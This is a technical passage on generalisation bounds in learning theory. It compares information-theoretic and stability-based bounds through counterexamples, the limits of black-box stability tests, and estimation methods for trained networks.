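The counterexample uses the same loss but changes the data. Each example is a one-hot vector, with the position of the 1 drawn uniformly from d = 2n² coordinates, so the loss is minus the corresponding coordinate of w. Gradient descent takes n² steps of size 1/n^1.5.

The gradient of the training loss is minus the average of the examples at every w, so the weights move in a straight line in the direction of that average. The step sizes add up to √n, which is just enough to reach the edge of the unit ball if all the examples differ. In that case, the output has weight 1/√n on each of the n coordinates in the training data and 0 on the rest.

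The loss on a training example is −1/√n. A new example falls on one of the training coordinates with probability only about 1/(2n), so the expected loss on new data is almost 0 and the generalisation gap is about 1/√n.

Third, we bound the stability parameter γ. Replacing one example moves the average by at most √2/n. The output is this average multiplied by √n and projected onto the ball, so it moves by at most √(2/n), which gives γ ≤ √(2/n).

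The fourth step is to measure the learner's conditional mutual information (CMI), which pairs each training example with an unused one. The output has positive weight on the training example's coordinate. Its weight on the unused example's coordinate is 0 unless another training example has the same coordinate, which happens with probability about 1/(2n). Someone who sees the output and one pair can therefore nearly always tell which example the learner used. The CMI is almost log 2 nats per pair at every sample size, so the bound stays near √(2 log 2), or 1.18.

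| Quantity | n = 100 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Uniform stability | 0.14 | 0.014 |
| CMI, one pair at a time | 1.17 | 1.18 |
| Individual example I(W; Z_i) | 1.63 | 2.23 |
| Mutual information I(S;W) | 1.77 | 2.33 |

The information bounds in the table use the fact that the losses here lie between −1 and 0. The general versions for convex problems are twice as large.

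Measuring information in the losses or predictions does not help, because the training example has a non-zero loss and the unused one usually has a loss of exactly 0. Haghifam and colleagues prove that the individual-example, CMI and loss-based bounds all stay above a constant. The bounds based on erasure information are even weaker. The problem is still easy to learn. For n = 100, every hypothesis has an expected loss between −0.0071 and 0.0071, so any output is close to the best.

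### Noise in the analysis

Harutyunyan and colleagues add Gaussian noise only in the proof and correct for how much it changes the losses. Haghifam and colleagues built a second problem in which this method fails for every noise level, even one chosen with full knowledge of μ.

Each example is now a list of d fair coin tosses, 0 or 1, where d = 1.5n² × 2^n, so about 1.5n² coordinates are 0 in all n training examples. The loss combines a squared penalty on the coordinates where the example is 1, a small linear term, and the largest positive weight. Gradient descent keeps the weights close to zero on most coordinates, but gives a weight of size 1/(n√(5n)) to each coordinate that is always 0 in the training data.

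These larger weights identify the training examples. A training example is 0 on all of the marked coordinates, while an unused example is 0 on all of them with probability about 2^(−1.5n²). The output therefore reveals nearly every coin toss in the CMI.

Hiding the marks requires noise about as large as the marks in each coordinate, and the noise is added to all d coordinates. For n = 10, d is 153,600 and the marked weights have size 0.014. Noise with an expected squared length of 0.01 has a standard deviation of 0.00026 per coordinate, about 55 times smaller than the marks. As n grows, either the noise is too weak to hide the marks or it changes the losses by a constant amount, while the true gap shrinks as 1/√n.

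Two high-probability bounds of the PAC-Bayes type, which compare the output distribution with a reference distribution, also fail on the same construction. Haghifam and colleagues leave open whether a different reference distribution would help. Their noise result uses a non-smooth loss, so it does not settle the smooth or strongly convex cases.

They measure the correction by the absolute change in loss because a signed correction would allow a circular argument. If the output were replaced with the zero vector, which reveals nothing about the training data and has no generalisation gap, the signed correction would equal the original gap, and the bound would be true but uninformative.

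### What an accurate learner must reveal

These examples concern gradient descent, and another algorithm might learn equally well while revealing less. Livni (2023), in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds*, shows that this is impossible in general. Suppose that with n examples a learner's expected loss is within ε of the best for every μ, where ε < 1/54. Then there is a convex problem and a distribution for which, up to constants and logarithms,

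I(S;W) ≥ Σ_i I(W; Z_i) ≥ d/(ε⁵n⁶)

If ε is of order 1/√n, the right side is d/n^3.5, so the information bound on the gap is of order √d/n^2.25. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with 100 examples this bound exceeds the actual rate of 1/√n when d is above about 10 million, and exceeds 1 when d is above about a billion.

In the proof, each example z has coordinates ±1/√d, and the loss is the squared distance ||w − z||². This loss is smooth and strongly convex, and the training losses of all hypotheses converge to their expected losses at a rate of 1/√n in any dimension. Livni's stronger result covers learners whose training loss is within order 1/n of the minimum. Their loss on new data is within order 1/n of the best, up to logarithms, but the information bound is at least of order √d/n.

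For the sample mean of 100 examples whose signs are fair and independent, the generalisation gap is 0.02 in every dimension d. But each coordinate of the mean carries about 0.005 nats of information on the same coordinate of any one training example, and this information adds up across coordinates. For d = 10,000, I(W; Z_i) is about 50 nats.

Adding noise reduces this information only slowly. Gaussian noise that raises the expected loss by 0.1 still leaves about 0.048 nats of information per coordinate about the whole sample, or 477 nats in total. As with Pensia and colleagues' noisy gradient methods, the dependence on dimension reappears in the loss that the noise adds.

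Livni's theorem implies little about the CMI, which is at most n log 2 in any dimension. *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi, 2025) reports that Attias and co-authors (2024) constructed convex problems, with dimension of order n⁴ log n, in which every accurate learner memorises a large fraction of its training data under some distribution. Memorised examples are those that someone with the pairs can recognise from the learner's output. The CMI is then proportional to n, so the bound does not shrink as n grows. Attias and co-authors did not test the CMI variants based on losses or predictions.

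### Subtracting the loss of a neighbouring output

The factor LR in the information bound comes from comparing each output with the zero vector. If the learner is stable, its output W is much closer to W^(i), the output after one example changes. Wang and Mao (2023), in *Sample-Conditioned Hypothesis Stability Sharpens Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*, therefore apply the decoupling argument to the difference between the losses of W and W^(i), aiming to replace the range of the loss with a stability parameter that shrinks as n grows.

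They define four conditions, which they call sample-conditioned hypothesis stability. The last column of the table gives the smallest constants for which a simple learner satisfies them. The learner receives 100 examples, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and outputs their mean, w. Its loss on an example z is 1 − wz.

| Condition | What it limits | Mean of 100 signs |
|---|---|---|
| A | Difference between the loss of an output and the expected loss of W^(i) given that output, in the worst case over outputs and test examples | 0.01 |
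| B | The same difference, in root mean square over outputs and fresh draws | 0.001 |
| C | Largest difference between the losses of W and W^(i) at any example that could have been in position i, averaged over pairs of outputs | 0.01 |
| D | Difference between the losses of W and W^(i) at Z_i, in root mean square | 0.014 |

For a learner that satisfies condition A with constant γ, their first theorem states

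|gap| ≤ (√2 γ/n) Σ_i √I(W; Z_i)

This bound is false, though it would improve on both the usual information bound and the usual stability bound if it held. For the mean of 100 signs, γ is 0.01 and I(W; Z_i) is about 0.005 nats, so the right side is 0.001, but the true gap is 0.01. Wang and Mao also state the bound with the uniform stability constant in place of γ. That constant is 0.02 here, so the right side is 0.002, which is still smaller than the gap.

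The proof wrongly averages the loss of W^(i) at Z_i as if the two were independent given W, when they are independent only before W is known. For example, if the mean is 0.1, the new mean is at most 0.1 when the removed sign was +1 and at least 0.1 when it was −1.

Conditioning on the other examples repairs the argument for a deterministic γ-uniformly stable learner. Fix S^-i, and let w_0 be the output when some fixed example fills position i. The expected loss of w_0 is the same on Z_i as on a fresh draw, so subtracting it from both sides of the comparison leaves the gap unchanged. What remains lies between −γ and γ, and the decoupling argument gives

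|gap| ≤ (√2 γ/n) Σ_i √I(W; Z_i | S^-i) ≤ γ√(2 I^-(S;W)/n)

The bound now uses erasure information. If the learner is ε-stable in erasure information with respect to μ, the gap is at most γ√(2ε). Uniform stability alone gives a bound of γ, so the combined bound is tighter only when ε is below half a nat per example. In the one-hot problem with n = 100, the output reveals Z_i completely once the other examples are known, so ε is 9.9 nats. The combined bound is then 0.63, compared with 0.14 from uniform stability alone.

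Another theorem by Wang and Mao avoids the error and handles the one-hot problem better. Suppose someone sees both outputs, W and W^(i), and is shown either Z_i or Z_i', chosen by a fair coin. Let I_i be the information that the example gives about the coin toss for a particular pair of outputs, and let Δ_i be the largest difference between their losses, as in condition C. Then

|gap| ≤ (√2/n) Σ_i E[Δ_i √I_i]

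Since I_i is at most log 2, the right side is at most 1.18 times the average of Δ_i. For the mean of 100 signs, the right side is 0.0118, just above the true gap.

In the one-hot problem, the example shown nearly always has weight in only one of the two outputs, which reveals the toss. The bound is about 1.18/√n, or 0.118 for n = 100, which shrinks at the correct rate. But the information term stays near log 2, so the decrease comes entirely from Δ_i. The replace-one identity bounds the gap by the average of Δ_i directly, without the factor of 1.18, so the information term contributes nothing here. Wang and Mao acknowledge that none of their information terms shrink in this example.

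Information can still help when it is hard to tell which output used an example. For regularised minimisation, another version of their bound improves on the standard stability bound if the average information is below 0.28 nats. They also support combining the two methods with the problem of two opposite vectors, where uniform stability fails but the ordinary information bound already has the right rate.

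### Projection and quantisation

Sefidgaran and colleagues replace the output with a simpler surrogate instead. They draw a random matrix Θ independently of the data, use it to project W to a much lower dimension k, and round the result. Multiplying the rounded vector by Θ returns it to the original space. Their theorem states

gap ≤ E√(2Δ²C/n) + ε

C is the information that the surrogate gives about the coin tosses in the CMI, with the pairs and Θ fixed. Δ² is the average squared difference between the surrogate's losses on the two examples in a pair. The theorem assumes that the surrogate's expected gap is at most ε below the original gap. Low dimension and coarse rounding limit the number of possible surrogates, and therefore C.

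They report bounds of order 1/√n on the counterexamples of Livni and of Attias and co-authors. For a class of non-convex problems whose loss depends on a linear function of the weights, the bounds are of order n^(−1/4).

The one-hot problem requires no projection. If the surrogate is W itself, ε is 0 and C is about n log 2. But the two losses in a pair differ by only about 1/√n, so Δ² is about 1/n and the bound is 1.18/√n. The earlier bounds failed because they allowed for losses as large as 1, which almost never occur.

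For Livni's squared distance, a single random direction is enough. On a fixed sample, the gap is linear in w because the ||w||² term appears in both the training loss and the loss on new data, and so cancels. Let Θ be a vector of independent standard Gaussians. The surrogate is Θ multiplied by an integer, obtained by randomly rounding ⟨Θ, W⟩ to a neighbouring integer in a way that preserves its expected value. The surrogate's average is exactly W, so it has the same expected gap as W and ε is 0. The integer contains at most about 1.6 nats in any dimension, and the average of Δ² is also bounded, so the bound is of order 1/√n.

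This doesn't contradict Livni's lower bound, because the surrogate has a much higher expected loss on new data than the original output. For the mean of 100 examples with fair signs and d = 10,000, the original output's expected loss is 1.01. The surrogate's is about 800, although its expected gap is still 0.02.

The condition on ε also uses a signed difference, so it allows the circular choice that Haghifam and colleagues described. If the surrogate is always zero, C is 0 and ε must be at least the gap. The theorem is informative only when a separate argument bounds ε, as linearity does here. Sefidgaran and colleagues use concentration inequalities to show that ε is small.

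They also conclude that good generalisation doesn't require memorisation, because every learner has a surrogate that doesn't memorise and has a comparable generalisation error. But they define generalisation error as the gap between population and training loss, and a learner that always outputs zero also has no gap and memorises nothing. Their result therefore doesn't show that an accurate learner can avoid memorisation.

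## Whether stability can be measured for a trained model

For a network trained on real data, μ is unknown and there is usually no formula for the effect of one example, so stability has to be found by computation. Drawing samples and retraining can estimate an average over μ, but not a worst case over all datasets. If two datasets that differ in one example give losses 0.3 apart, then γ is at least 0.3, but finding only smaller differences, however many, does not show that γ is small. The vote among 101 labels has γ = 1 because one label decides the result when the other 100 split evenly. When 90% of labels under μ are ones, such a split occurs in only about one sample in 2 × 10^23. Kim and Barber (2021), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, therefore call uniform stability unsuitable as a target for statistical inference.

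### Retraining with one example swapped

The direct way to measure average stability follows its definition. An experimenter trains a model on n examples, replaces a random one with a held-out example, retrains with the same random seed, and records the absolute change in loss on the held-out example. The experimenter then repeats this with new data and averages the results. The seed should stay the same because runs with different seeds can differ even on identical data.

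The average signed change in loss is the generalisation gap, which can be estimated from a single run and held-out data. Retraining is therefore worth doing only to measure quantities that ignore the sign of the change.

Each comparison takes two training runs and n + 1 new examples. Making every swap in the same sample needs less data, but it estimates the stability at that sample, which can be far from the average over samples. In the vote among 101 fair labels, about 84% of samples have a margin of at least three votes, and no single swap changes the result. In the other 16%, the margin is one vote, and replacing a random label with a fresh draw changes the result about 25% of the time. An experimenter with one sample would find either 0 or about 0.25, while the average is 0.0398.

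### What a black-box test can certify

Kim and Barber study what an experimenter can prove by running an algorithm without reading its code. They call an algorithm (ε, δ)-stable, for a given data distribution μ and sample size n, if removing one training example changes its prediction at a new input by more than ε with probability at most δ. Their test divides the data into κ separate samples, compares the predictions with and without one example on each, and counts the changes larger than ε. It certifies the algorithm as stable if the count is below a threshold, which is set so that an unstable algorithm passes with probability at most α.

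Suppose δ = 0.01 and α = 0.05. Even if no comparison shows a large change, the test needs 299 comparisons to certify the algorithm outright, because 0.99^298 is just above 0.05. For n = 10,000, this requires about 3 million examples and 598 training runs.

With less data, the test rarely certifies anything. If a large change has true probability δ*, and κ is small enough that a single large change rules out certification, a stable algorithm passes with probability

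α((1 − δ*)/(1 − δ))^κ

κ = 1 is the usual case for someone who wants to train on all the available data and check stability at that sample size. In this case, an algorithm that never shows a large change passes 5.05% of the time, while an unstable one can pass up to 5% of the time.

Kim and Barber also prove that no black-box test valid for every algorithm and every μ can exceed this probability, even with many rounds of retraining on resampled or invented data. The argument for real-valued labels has three steps.

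We first choose a label y* that the test has zero probability of using. We then change the algorithm so that it becomes very unstable whenever y* appears in its training data, and change μ so that y* appears with a small probability c.

Second, a sample of n examples avoids y* with probability (1 − c)^n. If c is chosen so that (1 − c)^n (1 − δ*) is just below 1 − δ, the altered algorithm narrowly fails to meet the definition, so a valid test certifies it with probability at most α.

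Third, the N labelled examples available to the test all avoid y* with probability (1 − c)^N. In that case, every run looks the same as it would with the original algorithm and μ. The test can therefore certify the original with probability at most α/(1 − c)^N, which is α((1 − δ*)/(1 − δ))^(N/n).

It hardly helps to know that the algorithm produces only simple models, such as linear functions, because the trigger is in the algorithm rather than the model.

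This proof needs infinitely many possible labels or inputs. *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* (Luo and Barber, 2024) extends the result to any kind of data and adds a limit on computation. If a test can feed the algorithm B training examples in total across all runs, its chance of certifying a stable algorithm is at most α((1 − δ*)/(1 − δ))^(B/n), however much data it has. With a budget of ten full runs and the same δ and α, the chance is at most 5.5%. This bound applies to randomised algorithms, and the bound for deterministic ones is similar. Luo and Barber conclude that, with limited data, exhaustive search is essentially the only method that works for every algorithm.

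The altered algorithm is contrived, and a user who can read the code can rule out a hidden trigger. Kim and Barber also point out that κ is large when someone only wants to study the algorithm at sample sizes far smaller than the available data.

Passing the test doesn't bound the generalisation gap, because the test measures the change at an independent input, where Kutin and Niyogi's nearest-point learner is also very stable. Kim and Barber intended the test for prediction intervals based on leaving out one example, whose guarantees rely on this kind of stability. An experimenter could instead measure the change in loss at the swapped example. For a loss in [0, 1], the gap would then be at most ε + δ. But using held-out data takes less computation. With 15,000 held-out examples and a single training run, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the model's loss on new data to within 0.01 with 95%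 confidence.

### Certificates from one sample

An analysis of the training code can cover worst cases that sampling would miss. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker published such a method in October 2026, using Abstract Gradient Training, which tracks an interval for each weight instead of a single value. At every training step, the interval contains the weight that would result from any dataset within k swaps of the observed one. Passing a test example through the network with these intervals gives an interval for its loss, and the width of that interval bounds how much the loss can change under those swaps.

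These certificates describe datasets near the observed sample, whereas the expected gap is an average over all samples. To connect them, let ε(s) be the stability at dataset s, and let k be the number of examples in which s differs from the observed sample. Define B as the largest value of ε(s)e^(−βk) over all datasets s. Distant datasets count for less, and swapping one observed example changes log B by at most β. McDiarmid's inequality then shows that the observed log B is unlikely to be far below its mean. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample,

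gap ≤ B exp(β√(n log(1/δ)/2) + nβ²/8)

For β = 1/√n and δ = 0.05, the exponential factor is 3.85. Suppose n = 500, the stability at the observed sample is 0.001, and the certified stability within k swaps is k + 1 times that value. Then B is at most 0.0086 and the bound on the gap is 0.033.

The method also needs the loss to have a finite range over all possible training sets. Clipping the gradients helps because it limits how far each weight can move. With gradients clipped at 0.1 and 100 steps of size 0.05, that limit is 0.5 for any training set.

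Most experiments used 500 training examples and a small classifier with one hidden layer of 16 units. Its inputs were MNIST digits reduced to 50 dimensions, ImageNet features from a frozen ResNet-18, or text embeddings from frozen language models such as Gemma-4-E2B. With 100 training steps, computing the bounds for 100 values of k took 2 to 3.5 seconds. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker report bounds orders of magnitude tighter than earlier provable ones. The bounds loosen with more layers, and longer training can also make the intervals too wide to be useful. The certificates cover only the training of the small classifier, not that of the large networks that supply some of its inputs.

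One version averages over test examples and needs a validation set, which could also be used to estimate the gap directly. With 1,000 validation examples, 100 values of k and a 5% allowance for validation error, that allowance alone adds at least 0.075M to the bound, where M is the certified range of the loss. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the same examples bounds the trained model's loss on new data to within 0.039M. The certificate's one advantage is that it bounds the expected gap over all samples, while the validation loss concerns only one trained model.

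### Estimating information

Information stability is harder to estimate than a change in loss, which requires only one number from each training run. A KL divergence compares the distributions of trained weights that two datasets produce, and each run gives only one sample, in a space with as many dimensions as the network has weights.

Suppose an experimenter trains a model 100 times on each of two datasets, divides the range of each weight in half, and counts how many runs land in each cell. Twenty weights give about a million cells, so if the weights are spread evenly, the two sets of runs will probably have no cell in common. The estimated divergence is then infinite, even if the two distributions are identical. The erasure information is even harder to estimate, because it compares each output distribution with a mixture over fresh draws and averages the result over samples.

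*A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, May 2026) describes the information term in a family of recent bounds as "intractable for practical optimizers". That term measures how the data affect the whole set of weights visited during training, so this judgement is not strictly about I(S;W). The survey covers work that replaces the term with a stability assumption on the whole training path. This removes the need to estimate information, but someone still has to show that the optimiser satisfies the assumption.

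*Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued L_p Correlation V_α* (Momeni Hamaneh, Mojahedian and Yassaee, 2026) also finds that dependence between the data and the weights can be very large and hard to estimate in networks with many parameters. Its measure of dependence includes total variation as a special case, up to a factor of two. The paper proposes estimating it from losses or predictions, which can have far fewer dimensions than the weights, as Harutyunyan, Raginsky and colleagues did with mutual information.

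### Smooth unique information

An earlier attempt to make the information computable, from 2021, kept the comparison between weights and smoothed them. Harutyunyan and colleagues started from the KL divergence between the output distributions with and without one example, which on average bounds that example's term in the erasure information. To keep it finite for deterministic learners, they added Gaussian noise with covariance Σ to the final weights in the analysis, which gives

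(1/2)(w − w_-i)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (w − w_-i)

where w and w_-i are the weights after training with and without example i. Adding noise with standard deviation σ to the predictions instead gives

(1/(2σ²)) E||f_w(X) − f_(w_-i)(X)||²

where f_w(X) is the network's prediction at a new input X. They call these two quantities smooth sample information and smooth functional sample information.

The second quantity is the average squared change in prediction, up to a constant. Halving the noise level σ multiplies it by four. Harutyunyan and colleagues set σ = 1, so the scores can rank examples, but their absolute size has little meaning. Since X is an independent input, a low average score does not bound the generalisation gap.

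Computing the scores exactly would require retraining the network once for each example. To avoid this, they replaced the network with a linear approximation around its starting weights. With squared loss, gradient descent on the approximation has an explicit solution at every training time. That solution depends on the neural tangent kernel, a matrix of inner products between the gradients of the network's outputs on different examples. Removing an example deletes its rows and columns from the matrix, and updating the matrix's inverse takes much less computation than retraining.

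They checked the approximation by retraining on two tasks with 1,000 examples each, telling handwritten 4s from 9s and cats from dogs. They compared it with influence functions, which use the gradient and curvature of the loss at the trained weights to estimate the effect of removing an example. The table gives the correlation between each method's estimates and the change in predictions after retraining, without weight decay.

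| Network | Linear approximation | Influence functions |
|---|---|---|
| One wide hidden layer, digits | 0.993 | 0.920 |
| Convolutional, digits, trained from scratch | 0.033 | 0.647 |
| Convolutional, digits, pretrained | 0.875 | 0.770 |
| ResNet-18, cats and dogs, pretrained | 0.877 | 0.530 |
| ResNet-50, cats and dogs, pretrained | 0.895 | 0.715 |

The linear approximation was about 30 times faster than influence functions and worked well for wide or pretrained networks, whose weights stay close enough to their starting values. It was almost useless for the small convolutional network trained from scratch.

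Unusual examples also tended to have higher scores. When the experimenters gave 10% of the examples wrong labels, the mislabelled examples scored higher on average. In a class of 4,000 dogs and 200 cats, the cats scored higher. Removing the lowest-scoring digits from a training set had little effect on test error at first. But once more than 80% of the examples were gone, removing the lowest-scoring digits did more harm than removing the highest-scoring ones, because many of the remaining examples were outliers. The scores depend on the network as well as the data. Their correlation was about 0.45 between two architectures and about 0.36 between different starting weights.

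### Following the gradients through training

Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, avoid the linear approximation by letting the kernel change during training. They analyse gradient flow, the limit of very small steps. Let g_S(0) be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the network's initial predictions on S. Training changes the prediction on Z_i by −G_S g_S(0), where the operator G_S accumulates the effect of the changing kernel over the whole run. Replacing Z_i with a fresh draw therefore moves the final prediction on Z_i by

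Δ_i = G_S g_S(0) − G_(S^(i)) g_(S^(i))(0)

By the replace-one identity, with Z_i and Z_i' exchanged, the expected generalisation gap is the average change in loss that these movements cause. The formula is exact for smooth networks, however much the kernel changes. In one experiment, the change in the kernel peaked at 4.8 times the kernel's initial size.

But the formula uses operators from both runs, one on S and one on S^(i), so it still requires retraining. An experimenter who has both trained networks can compare their predictions directly.

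Litman and Guo also give an estimate that needs only one run. It uses derivatives to approximate how each example's loss would change if the example counted for less in training. For the mean of n coin tosses with squared loss, their estimate of the gap is 2L_S(W)/(n − 1). With ten fair tosses, the average training loss is 0.225, so the average estimate is 0.05, which equals the true gap.

The estimate is a first-order approximation, so it can miss sudden changes. In the vote among 101 fair labels, slightly reducing the weight of one label never changes the result, so the estimate is always 0, while the gap is 0.0398. The theory does not cover the vote, because the vote is not a smooth network, but a network whose output changes sharply when one example is removed could cause a similar error.

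Their main experiments test an optimiser based on a one-step version of the idea, which suppresses a weight's update when its gradients vary too much compared with their average. With it, a small transformer learning modular division reached 95% accuracy on held-out examples after 5,950 steps, compared with 29,450 for the standard optimiser AdamW. This result supports the optimiser but doesn't show how accurately the single-run formula estimates the gap.

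### When the sample cannot reveal the gap

For some learners, the gap cannot be calculated from the training sample. Gastpar and co-authors study this problem in *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (2025). According to Momeni Hamaneh and colleagues' summary, an algorithm has tight bounds if and only if the variance of L_μ(W), given the sample, is small. For a deterministic learner, this variance comes from uncertainty about μ. The best estimate of L_μ(W) is its mean given the sample, and the variance is the expected squared error of that estimate.

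Given the sample, the majority vote's loss on new data has a small variance. If all values of p are equally likely beforehand and 91 of the 101 labels are ones, the standard deviation of that loss is about 0.03.

Parity functions give a large variance in the loss on new data. Suppose each input is a random string of 20 bits, and the label is 1 if a hidden subset of those bits contains an odd number of ones. After 19 non-redundant examples, exactly two subsets fit the data. If all subsets were equally likely beforehand, a learner that picks one of the two is right half the time. Its training loss is 0 either way, but its loss on new data is 0 if it picked correctly and 0.5 if it did not. The standard deviation is 0.25, and the sample contains no information that could reduce it. The learner is also unstable, because if it picked the wrong subset, replacing one example with a fresh draw rules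 that subset out half the time.

Ten held-out examples would be nearly enough to tell whether the learned subset is the right one, since the wrong subset labels all ten correctly with probability 1/1,024. But adding those ten to the training sample would identify the right subset with probability 1,023/1,024.
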